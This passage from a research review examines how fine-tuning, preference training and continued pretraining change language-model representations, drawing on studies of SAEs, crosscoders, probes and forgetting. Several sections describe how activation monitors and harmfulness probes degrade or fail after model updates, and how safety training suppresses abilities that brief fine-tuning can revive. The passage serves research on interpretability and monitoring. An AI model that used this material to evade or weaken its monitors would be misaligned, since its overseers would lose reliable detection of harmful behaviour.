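| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives the lowest value as 0.509 instead of 0.557.) Chopra concludes that meaning changes substantially even though the activations are stable. Another possible explanation is that the SAE makes small shifts look large.

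There is a good case for the first reading. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, which leaves room for large changes in weak features. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a part of length 10 that is the same for all tokens and a perpendicular part of length 2 that carries all the information about the token. If fine-tuning replaced the second part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before it computes its features, so this problem can affect it less.

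The second reading is also plausible, because these SAEs set a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. For example, if four features have a value of 1.1 and a small shift lowers two of them to 0.95, the cosine between the old and new values is 0.997 before the threshold is applied. A threshold of 1 then sets those two features to zero, and the cosine drops to 0.71. A large dictionary may also contain several features with nearly the same direction, and a slight shift could switch one off and another on with little change in meaning.

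At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variation in how the activations changed. One broad shift may therefore have pushed many features across their thresholds, which would look like many separate changes.

Chopra doesn't report the obvious control, which would be to shift the original activations by the same amount in random directions and measure how far the SAE cosine falls. The size of the shift may not fully explain the change in SAE features. In the table, tool calling changed the layer 22 activations slightly more than refusal training did, but changed the SAE features much less. However, the two tasks used different test texts, and tool calling had only 13.

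Both effects probably contribute. The drop to 0.557 suggests that fine-tuning changed something beyond the strongest directions, but it doesn't measure the share of meaning that changed. Chopra also tested each fine-tuned model only on its own task, where the BERT results suggest that changes are largest. The crosscoder comparison is another reason for doubt, since most of the features it identified were shared even after the much larger change from a base model to a chat model, although its method favours finding shared features.

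Chopra's more specific claims are weaker. To find out which features the fine-tuning disturbed, Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. For refusal training, Chopra counts 30 such features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the method lists ten features for each direction it selects, and it selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts reflect the number of directions rather than how many features were disturbed. Chopra also reports that 40 percent of the disturbed features at layer 22 in the inference model concerned computer code, but this is only four features out of ten.

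An SAE can "transfer" to a fine-tuned model in the sense that it still reconstructs activations accurately, or in the sense that the same features still fire on the same inputs. Chopra measured only the second. The paper cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that reconstruction is fragile after fine-tuning, although the post's title says that SAEs "(usually) transfer" between base and chat models. Chopra's result and Kissane's could both be right, because an SAE can reconstruct a vector well with a different set of features.

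The second kind of transfer matters most for someone who uses a single SAE feature as a monitor. If fine-tuning pushes a harmfulness feature's activation just below its threshold, the monitor fails even if the model's own representation has barely changed.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning might be expected to change representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. It strengthens answers the model can already produce, whereas supervised fine-tuning often trains the model to imitate text from elsewhere. Minder and colleagues examined one case of reinforcement learning, the Qwen reasoning model. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no new features at the strict cut-off and 22 at the looser one of 0.6, compared with 158 for medical training and 2,035 for Gemma's chat training.

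These numbers fit the expectation but can't confirm it. The Qwen model had already learned to reason before the extra reinforcement learning began, so it may have had less to change. The pairs also differ in their training data and in how much their behavior changed, and the Qwen pair comes from a different model family. Counting new features with a crosscoder would also miss old features that changed direction or that later layers began to use differently.

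It is therefore still unclear from this evidence whether reinforcement learning changes representations less than imitation does. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same problems to the same accuracy, one by imitation and one by reinforcement. Researchers could then compare each copy's representations with the original's, on unrelated text as well as on the task, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

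## Stable concepts whose downstream use changes

Crosscoder counts miss changed use, which is easiest to see at the last step of a language model, the unembedding.

### One hidden state, two answers

Researchers call the final activation vector the hidden state, *h*. The unembedding has one row *w* per token, and the token's score (its logit) is the dot product *h* · *w*. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

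Δ(*h* · *w*) = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The first term comes from a change in the hidden state and the second from a change in the row. The third is zero unless both have changed. The scores alone don't show which term is responsible.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the second encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural (2) or singular (−2). After "The keys to the cabinet", the state is (1, 2). After "The key to the cabinets", it is (1, −2). Training leaves both states alone but changes the rows for "is" and "are":

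| Readout | Row for "is" | Row for "are" | Scores for "is" and "are", plural subject | Scores for "is" and "are", singular subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.0 |
| Later | (0.8, −0.3) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.2 and 1.4 | 1.4 and −0.6 |

The early readout scores "is" higher than "are" for both sentences, so it gets the plural one wrong. The later readout gets both right. The score for "are" after the plural subject rises from 0.8 to 1.4, entirely because of the second term, *h* · Δ*w* = 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A probe that read the second number would have been right at both checkpoints, because the network kept the feature and changed only how it used it.

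The same equation applies inside the network, because middle layers also multiply the activations they receive by their weights.

### The readout in early pretraining

*Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) reports a case of this in Pythia-1B. At step 1,000 of pretraining, the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's unembedding to the same hidden state makes "are" more probable.

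To follow the readout through training, they fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding at 32 checkpoints, instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through pretraining. In Pythia-160M, broad word categories such as nouns for animals became decodable from the rows by step 1,000, roughly when Ge and colleagues saw features change direction in a middle layer. OLMo-2-7B had a similar peak in reorganization 1 to 3 percent of the way through its main pretraining phase, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

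In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the hidden states could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Slow learning in the readout can't fully explain this gap, because the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same hidden states. The hidden states probably also had to change so that the information lay in a direction the readout could use.

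Other readout swaps gave mixed results. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50, and a later readout still helped after He and colleagues corrected for rotation. On verb agreement, the final readout raised accuracy on the step-1,000 states from 80 to 92.5 percent. But when they rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better readout.

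They then tested whether the readout's learning speed matters by training models with 31 million weights from the same starting point and changing only the learning rate of the unembedding. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier, and the gap between what a probe could decode about how common the next token is and what the model expressed about it was smaller. The gap closed by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 at both the normal rate and four times that rate. The final losses differed by at most 0.06.

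This is evidence that the readout plays a causal role, but each setting had only one run, and a faster readout also changes the hidden states that train alongside it. The unembedding made up about 42 percent of the weights in these small models, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B.

The lag mostly disappears early in pretraining. After that, each checkpoint's hidden states work best with its own readout or that of a neighbouring checkpoint. If a fine-tuned model stops expressing a concept, the cause is therefore more likely to be in the layers before the readout.

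### Wrappers and bypasses

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early account of what fine-tuning does to an existing ability in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small transformers to count letters, mostly *a*, in artificial strings. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b* in strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could do well by counting *a* and adding one.

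They call an added step like this a *wrapper*. If the old ability computes *f*(*x*), the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is the wrapper. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*s. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations.

Further training on the original task revived the old ability quickly in some cases. A model that had seen plenty of *b*-counting in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 steps, while one that had seen very little needed about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to count *a*. The paper's claim that "a few gradient steps" are enough is too strong for models that had seen very little *b*-counting. A larger learning rate also changed the underlying computation in some settings.

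Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that write children's stories, after fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. In one version, 12 percent of the stories still had a twist, and this rose to 56 percent after 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12 to 31 percent. Several other versions still produced twists in 31 to 69 percent of stories before any retraining, so the fine-tuning had barely suppressed them.

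In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one, measured against the original model. The rejected texts were toxic.

They looked at the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Its output is a sum over neurons:

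output = Σᵢ σ(*k*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

Here *x* is the incoming activation vector, and σ turns *k*ᵢ · *x* into the neuron's activation. The larger this activation, the more of the vector *v*ᵢ the neuron adds to the output. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose *v* promotes swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's last layer lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

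DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in *x*, which lowered *k* · *x* and made the toxic neurons less active. In the logit equation, this corresponds to a changed input with nearly unchanged weights. Multiplying the *k* vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten raised the score back to 0.458.

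Jain and colleagues' wrappers are confined to a few neurons, while the shift in GPT-2 is spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model might explain the difference.

### What has held up since

The finding that preference training changes the weights only slightly has held up well. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested four models, one of which was Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons' *v* vectors before and after DPO again had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

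The explanation based on toxic neurons has held up less well. When Yang and colleagues gave only the 256 most toxic neurons their post-DPO activations, they reproduced just 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. DPO had changed activations throughout the model. Slightly more than half of the neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed more. Patching all the neurons that pushed less reproduced 85 to 121 percent of the effect. The figure can exceed 100 percent because this patch leaves out the neurons that pushed more towards toxicity.

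Recent evidence also suggests that training often suppresses an ability without erasing it. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget everything outside one chosen domain. Fine-tuning the model afterward on only 400 general instruction examples raised the success rate of attacks to about 40 percent. The paper cites three studies from 2025 that found the same weakness in other unlearning methods.

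Revival isn't always quick. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behavior from slower forgetting, and found that relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning. The wrapper account therefore describes brief, gentle fine-tuning reasonably well, as long as a "wrapper" can involve more than a handful of neurons.

### Judgments of authorship and truth

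Jain and colleagues and Lee and colleagues studied training with a known target. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked what ordinary post-training does to judgments that nobody had set out to change. The study compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion weights each) with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer "AI" to "human".

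The study measures how well these preferences separate the two kinds of text with *d*′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from the psychology of perception. Laubrock computes it from the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text:

*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUC)

The function *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. An AUC of 0.5, the result expected from guessing, gives a *d*′ of 0. An AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A general bias towards "human" lowers every text's score equally and leaves *d*′ unchanged. A negative *d*′ means that the model's scores put the texts in the wrong order, which such a bias can't explain.

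Probes separated the texts well, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The *d*′ of the models' own answers was often close to 0 or below it, and post-training lowered it by an average of 0.34 (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, this would lower the AUC from 0.5 to about 0.4.

The decline varied widely between models. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's *d*′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68, but two of the six families hardly changed on average. Across three wordings of the question, the mean change was −0.29, and *d*′ fell in 39 of 54 comparisons. In most conditions the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the decline is mainly in the preferences behind the answers, and a user might not notice it. Where developers had published checkpoints from each stage of post-training,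 most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning.

Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them either that 20 percent or that 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20 to 80 percent should shift an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase arose because the post-trained models generally gave more extreme scores.

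On another judgment, post-training helped. The models had to say whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the base models separated true from false statements perfectly, which gives the highest *d*′ possible with this many statements, 4.54. The models' answers did not always match:

| Model | *d*′ of answers, base model | *d*′ of answers, post-trained model |
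|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma base models rarely answered with "True" or "False", so their first values are uncertain. A third judgment, whether a hotel review was genuine, gave inconclusive results.

### Where post-training made the difference

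The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so a question placed after the text can't affect how the model processes the text. A change at the text positions would suggest that the model represents the text differently, and a change only at later positions would suggest that it uses the text differently.

At the text positions, a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the post-trained model, and vice versa. The average loss in *d*′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Probes on the longer texts were mostly at their maximum score, which can hide small losses. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss there was 0.16. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in the upper layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. In four of the six families, even a new probe trained on the post-trained model did worse at this position on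 at least one type of text, so some information had become harder to decode.

Laubrock then stitched layers from different checkpoints together without a linear map between them. In the base version of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, the answers about textbook summaries had a *d*′ of 0.43. After supervised fine-tuning it was −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers of the base model and the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and the opposite hybrid scored −0.50. The early layers therefore strongly affected the score, which doesn't fit the idea that post-training only adjusts the final output. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so the stitching itself also affected the results.

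In activation patching at layer 16, replacing the fine-tuned Apertus's activations for the text with the base model's had little effect (−0.11), but replacing those for the question and answer cue restored *d*′ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

The text activations made no difference at any layer in OLMo 2, but in Apertus they accounted for roughly a quarter to two thirds of the change at several layers up to layer 12. Post-training had therefore changed how Apertus represented the text itself.

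The representation of negation changed more clearly than that of authorship. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone transferred 82 percent of the improvement to the base model, so the base model's later layers could use the new representation without any change to their weights. The highest share was 45 percent in Gemma 3 12B, 23 percent in Apertus and 19 percent in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the improvement had reached the positions after the statement by about the middle of the network. Changed use describes most of the effect on authorship well, but not the effect on negation in OLMo 2.

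Other researchers can't fully check the authorship results because the students who wrote the chats haven't yet been asked for consent to publish them, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. Laubrock added the negated statements partly because they are public and come with code to repeat the main analyses. It is unclear whether larger models would judge authorship as badly.

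### How 2,000 labels changed the answers

The supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true. Laubrock searched the same data for requests to judge whether an AI had written a text and found none. This suggests that post-training improves a judgment when the data contain valid examples of it, but the search covered only two datasets and could have missed unusually worded requests.

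A training experiment tested the idea more directly. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and added 1,994 authorship judgments about German news articles. The labels were correct for some copies and random for others:

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
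| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The values are *d*′, averaged over three random seeds. The correct labels greatly improved answers on news and textbooks but made answers on chats worse than guessing. Probes at the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss.

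The reversal on chats occurs because the features that distinguish AI news from human news point slightly the wrong way for chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also put the chats in the wrong order, with a *d*′ of −0.44. Training on the labels seems to have made the model rely on features it already had, even on texts where those features mislead. Safety training could have the same problem if developers drew all their examples from one kind of request.

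The experiment shows that a few labels can set the direction of a judgment. It doesn't identify the cause of the original decline, because training on the 20,000 conversations without added judgments didn't reproduce that decline. Those conversations were only about 2 percent of the official fine-tuning data, and Laubrock used LoRA instead of training all the weights.

### Decodable information and used information

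An objection to all this is that the model may never have used the information the probes decode, in which case it can't have stopped using it.

The authorship results are quite vulnerable to this objection. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. On the chats, a probe on the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached a *d*′ of 1.48. The probes therefore show that the texts differ and that the difference is still present inside the network, but not that the model has a concept of AI authorship.

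The perfect probe scores on negated statements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every statement in that set was negated. A probe could get them all right by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and reversing the answer, even if the model had never combined the fact with the word "not". A probe trained on ordinary statements gave a *d*′ of −1.43 on the negated ones in the Apertus base model and 3.05 after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to account for negation when it encodes truth, which the base model may not have done.

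Different interventions can answer different parts of the objection. He et al. applied Pythia-1B's final readout to hidden states from step 1,000 and removed eight of the readout's features. Accuracy on verb agreement fell from 90 to 48.7 percent, while removing similar random features left it at 93.1 percent. This is good evidence that the final readout uses those feature directions, but not that the model used them at step 1,000.

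Exchanging activations between checkpoints shows that the difference in answers depends on what the model has computed at particular positions. Laubrock's main conclusion therefore relies more on stitching and patching than on probes. But each exchange replaces everything at those positions, so it can't show that the decoded feature caused the difference.

Steering is more specific because it moves the activations along one direction. When Laubrock steered along the truth direction at the answer position, the answers of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus models shifted the expected way, and by more than they did with control directions. The base models showed no clear effect. This pattern would be expected if fine-tuning changed how the models use the truth direction. But at the answer position, a model that answers correctly has nearly the same direction for "true" and for its own answer,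 so Laubrock treats the result only as a consistency check.

The training experiment also provides a test. If correct news labels teach a model to use the base model's news features, its answers should correlate with the news probe's output across chats. The correlation was 0.68 for models trained on correct labels and 0.04 for those trained on random ones. The answers of the models trained on correct labels correlated less with classifiers that used only words (0.32) or strings of characters (0.43). These models therefore seem to have learned to use something in the base model's representation that these simple text statistics don't capture.

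Even a successful intervention may not show what training did. Boosting seven toxic neurons made GPT-2 toxic again after DPO, so those neurons can still produce toxic text. But Yang and colleagues' patching showed that turning such neurons down accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect. Zhao and colleagues shifted harmfulness separately from refusal, but only within single models. To find out what training changed, researchers would have to repeat the same shift before and after training.

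## Slow drift under continued pretraining and long fine-tuning

A model can stop expressing a concept that its activations still encode. But the encoding may not last, because every further training step changes the weights a little. Continued pretraining can run to billions of tokens, so even small changes can add up.

### A grammar with half of its rules deleted

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, by Luo, Lee and colleagues, measures how long an unused encoding lasts. It uses an artificial grammar so that all the hidden structure is known. The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. At each level, every symbol has six alternative pairs, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back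 from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

The team pretrained transformers with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. Each sequence involves 15 replacements, so the number of possible sequences fell by a factor of 2¹⁵, from about 11 trillion to 344 million. The new data contained no new rules, and the training did not explicitly penalize using deleted ones.

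At first, about half of the replacements in the networks' own output used deleted rules. This share soon fell to near zero, first for the rules that produce the tokens and last for the rule at the top of the tree. The time this took at level ℓ grew roughly as *k*^(ℓ/2), where *k* is the number of rules kept per symbol. With *k* = 3, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the weaker statistical link between higher-level symbols and the next token, though their derivation strictly holds only for the bottom level.

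To test whether the networks still recognized the deleted rules, the team replaced one pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states. The states stayed nearly identical long after the networks had stopped generating deleted rules, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Until then, the networks could also use deleted rules earlier in a sequence to predict its last token almost as well as possible. But even when prompted with a sequence containing deleted rules, they rarely generated more of them.

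### Why the learning rate affects the two times differently

The networks trained with Adam, a common optimizer that scales each update so that a weight moves by about the learning rate *η*, however large the gradient is. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it travels a distance of about *ηt* in *t* steps. If their directions are random, it travels only about *η*√*t*. The time needed to cover a distance *D* is therefore

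steady push: *t* ≈ *D*/*η*

random noise: *t* ≈ (*D*/*η*)²

Luo and colleagues proposed that a steady push suppresses the deleted rules in the output, while random noise gradually degrades their representations. If so, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take 10 times as long and degradation 100 times as long. The team tried three learning rates spanning a tenfold range, and both durations changed as predicted.

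A developer can therefore get the same change in behavior with less damage by training more slowly. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, the steady push moves the weights the same distance, but the noise moves them only √10/10, or about a third, as far as before.

In another test, the team removed the continued pressure against the deleted rules by changing the loss to ignore any token whose score was already far below the highest one. The share of deleted rules in the output then stopped falling at a small value, but their representations decayed just as before. That pressure therefore did not cause the decay.

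Weight decay speeds up the loss by moving all the weights towards zero over roughly 1/(*ηλ*) steps, where *λ* is its strength. With *η* = 0.0001 and *λ* = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time the noise needed, the representations disappeared sooner. The team also tried pulling the weights towards their pretrained values *θ*₀ at every step:

*θ* (new) = *θ* + *ηλ*(*θ*₀ − *θ*)

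A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor the pull changed how quickly the networks stopped generating deleted rules. A developer could use such a pull to protect features that the new data don't exercise, though it would also protect unwanted abilities that fine-tuning had only suppressed.

The evidence that the networks eventually lost the representations is good but not conclusive. The team trained linear probes to identify a hidden symbol using only sequences with kept rules, then tested them on sequences with deleted rules. The probes' failure late in the networks' training could mean that the networks had separated the deleted synonyms from the kept ones while still encoding both, in which case a probe trained on deleted rules might have succeeded. However, the networks also got worse at predicting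 from contexts that contained deleted rules and began to continue them with ungrammatical sequences, which makes real loss more likely.

### Forgetting that brief retraining reverses

Zheng and colleagues (2025) call forgetting *spurious* if brief retraining restores what a model seems to have forgotten. Luo and colleagues tested for this by retraining their networks on the full grammar. When retraining began after the deleted rules were suppressed but before their representations decayed, the networks relearned the three upper levels faster than a new network learned them. When it began from the latest checkpoint, only the top level came back faster, and the other three took longer than in a new network. This test used one random seed.

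Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what survives. Relearning slowed while the probes were still almost perfect, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less probable and the networks had to undo more suppression. Relearning may also be fast even if little survives, because knowing the kept rules probably helps a network learn the deleted ones. A network trained only on the kept rules would therefore have been a better comparison than a new one.

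The team included this kind of control in an experiment with real text. They pretrained a model with 34 million weights on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100. When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, its French recovered almost at once. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, it recovered French nearly as slowly as a model that had seen only English learned it. The English-only model learned French faster than a new model did.

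French was easy to recover only for a short period. At 32,768 tokens per step, that period ended somewhere between 3.3 and 33 million tokens of English, which is 0.1 to 1 percent of the amount used in pretraining and a small fraction of a typical continued-pretraining run. But the model was small, the new data contained no French, and there was only one fine-tuning run per language. The team also didn't test how the learning rate affected the result, so noise may not explain the loss of French. English and Turkish showed a similar gap between suppression and representational change. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, the gap appeared only in some cases.

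### Probes that stop working

A feature can survive further training even when a probe trained earlier no longer detects it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all three random seeds. An affine map, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations without labels, fully restored the probes' accuracy, which shows that the information was still present. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the layer's activations had also stretched or sheared somewhat.

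Dingeto doesn't name the model in this experiment, but it was almost certainly one of the paper's small transformers, trained from scratch on stories such as one about Mia, who carries a compass through a forest. Each story came from a template with five blanks, filled from lists of 8 to 20 words. Some of the paper's runs on this data lasted only 3,000 steps, so 1,500 steps could be half of a training run. The result is therefore closer to the early turn of features in Pythia than to an update of a finished language model.

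The affine map also restored probes between networks trained from different random seeds. These networks had never shared a feature, but each had learned to encode the same words. Restoring a probe therefore shows that the later network encodes the same distinctions linearly. It doesn't show that a feature moved continuously from the old direction to the new one, because the network could have dropped the feature and learned it again.

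Larger models give some support for the main finding. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for safety-related properties on two chat models with 2 and 7 billion weights, then updated the models and tested the probes without retraining them. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the probes' AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of the tests. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, caused such a drop in only about 2 percent.

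Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 percent of tests across all updates, compared with 36 percent for harmfulness. AUC can also understate the practical loss. For harmfulness, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

In the tests where Duan tried new probes, they recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. In a separate set of tests, a map fitted without labels repaired all 111 stale cases. Duan leniently counted a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC, but the harmfulness and privacy probes returned to about their original scores. Most of the damage therefore came from representations moving, at least after these fairly light updates.

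### Probes that keep working

Other probes have lasted much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining had an AUC of 0.76 at that step and 0.75 at the last checkpoint, over a million steps later. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 had an AUC of 0.78 at the last checkpoint. For Apertus 8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by step 2,627,000.

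The team goes too far in concluding that the relationship between hidden states and correct answers doesn't depend on the specific weights, because the probe may partly be recognizing hard questions. The probe is a small transformer that reads every layer, including the input embeddings, and a question that is hard at one checkpoint is often hard at the next. When the team damaged OLMo by adding noise to its weights, OLMo's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted a fall only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe's AUC across questions hardly changed. Linear probes did poorly on this task even at their own checkpoint, so the result also provides little evidence about whether a single direction stays in place.

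The token position a probe reads matters too. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Laubrock found that post-training degraded old probes only a little when they read the text itself, but much more when they read the position where the answer forms. This difference in position may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A monitor that reads a request's own tokens might therefore stay accurate longer than one that reads the end of the prompt, though neither study tested this for harmfulness.

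*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes also still work after distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one. A probe can transfer despite the rotation because it depends on only one direction. If that direction turns by 20 degrees, the old probe still picks up 94 percent of the feature's length. Other directions in the layer can turn much further without affecting the probe.

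### Continued pretraining on medical text

Fine-tuning BERT mostly changed its upper layers. Continued pretraining can have lasting effects in lower layers, as Touchent and de la Clergerie found when they trained a 22-layer BERT-style French model on 10 billion tokens of medical text. One version learned to fill in missing words throughout. The other learned to predict the next token, then returned to filling in missing words for another billion tokens. The second version did better on eight medical tasks, averaging 61.6 compared with 58.9 for the first.

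To find out which layers produced the benefit, they froze part of the network during the next-token phase. Freezing the lowest eight layers, where CKA had shown the clearest effect of the objective, removed the benefit, while freezing the next seven preserved it. They suggest that next-token prediction changes the lowest layers more because it provides a training signal at every position, whereas filling in missing words provides one only at the masked positions. The next-token phase helped less in English, where scores rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points, probably because the English model had already seen medical text.

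The change persisted after training returned to the original objective of filling in missing words. After 1.5 billion tokens of this training, the CKA divergence between the versions had settled near 56.5 percent, and it varied by only 0.6 points over the next 8 billion. Returning to an earlier objective therefore doesn't necessarily restore the earlier representation.

This experiment compares two retrained models, so it doesn't directly measure how much either kept from the original. The control for random variation gives a rough idea. Its divergence of 49.7 percent means a CKA of about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. Both copies in the control started from the same model, so in a layer with this divergence at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the original, a CKA of 0.87 or less. Unless outliers exaggerated the change, continued pretraining altered the representation substantially,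 even apart from the choice of objective.

### When a feature moves and when it is lost

For a clear case of loss, probes have to fail even after retraining. Dingeto found one in Pythia-160M. During continued pretraining, an additional loss made the model's activations encode, among other things, which of 64 common words had appeared eight tokens earlier. Dingeto then removed this loss and trained the model on 131 million tokens of ordinary web text. At each checkpoint, a new probe tried to identify the word:

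| Steps after removal | Accuracy, model with the additional loss | Accuracy, comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 11.5% |
| 250 | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 16.9% | 13.6% |

The same thing happened with new text of the kind the model had trained on before, so a change of subject matter wasn't the cause. Applying the additional loss at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89.1 percent. Information about words the additional loss had never covered stayed about as decodable as before. Each condition had only one run.

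This loss was much faster than the decay in the artificial grammar, although the learning rate was the same, so random noise is probably not the main cause. More likely, the added information did little to help ordinary language modelling, and training quickly reused the directions that encoded it. A safety feature that developers add during post-training could be at similar risk if it doesn't help the model perform well in later training.

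Movement and loss can also occur together. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a language model was trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe from the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the drop. According to the paper, the recovered and unrecovered halves should not be read as rotation and loss, because a linear probe can also do worse when an encoding becomes less linear.

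New data can disrupt a feature more directly by changing what it depends on. Luo and colleagues redrew all the rules at only one level of their grammar. The networks could still use the levels below, but had to relearn the levels above, even though the rules there hadn't changed. Redrawing the lowest level raised the loss to about that of random guessing, because the network could no longer recognize the symbols that the higher-level rules applied to. This is closer to an ontological crisis than noise or rotation is, though the probes tracked only how the networks adapted to the new grammar, so they can't show whether the old representations had disappeared.

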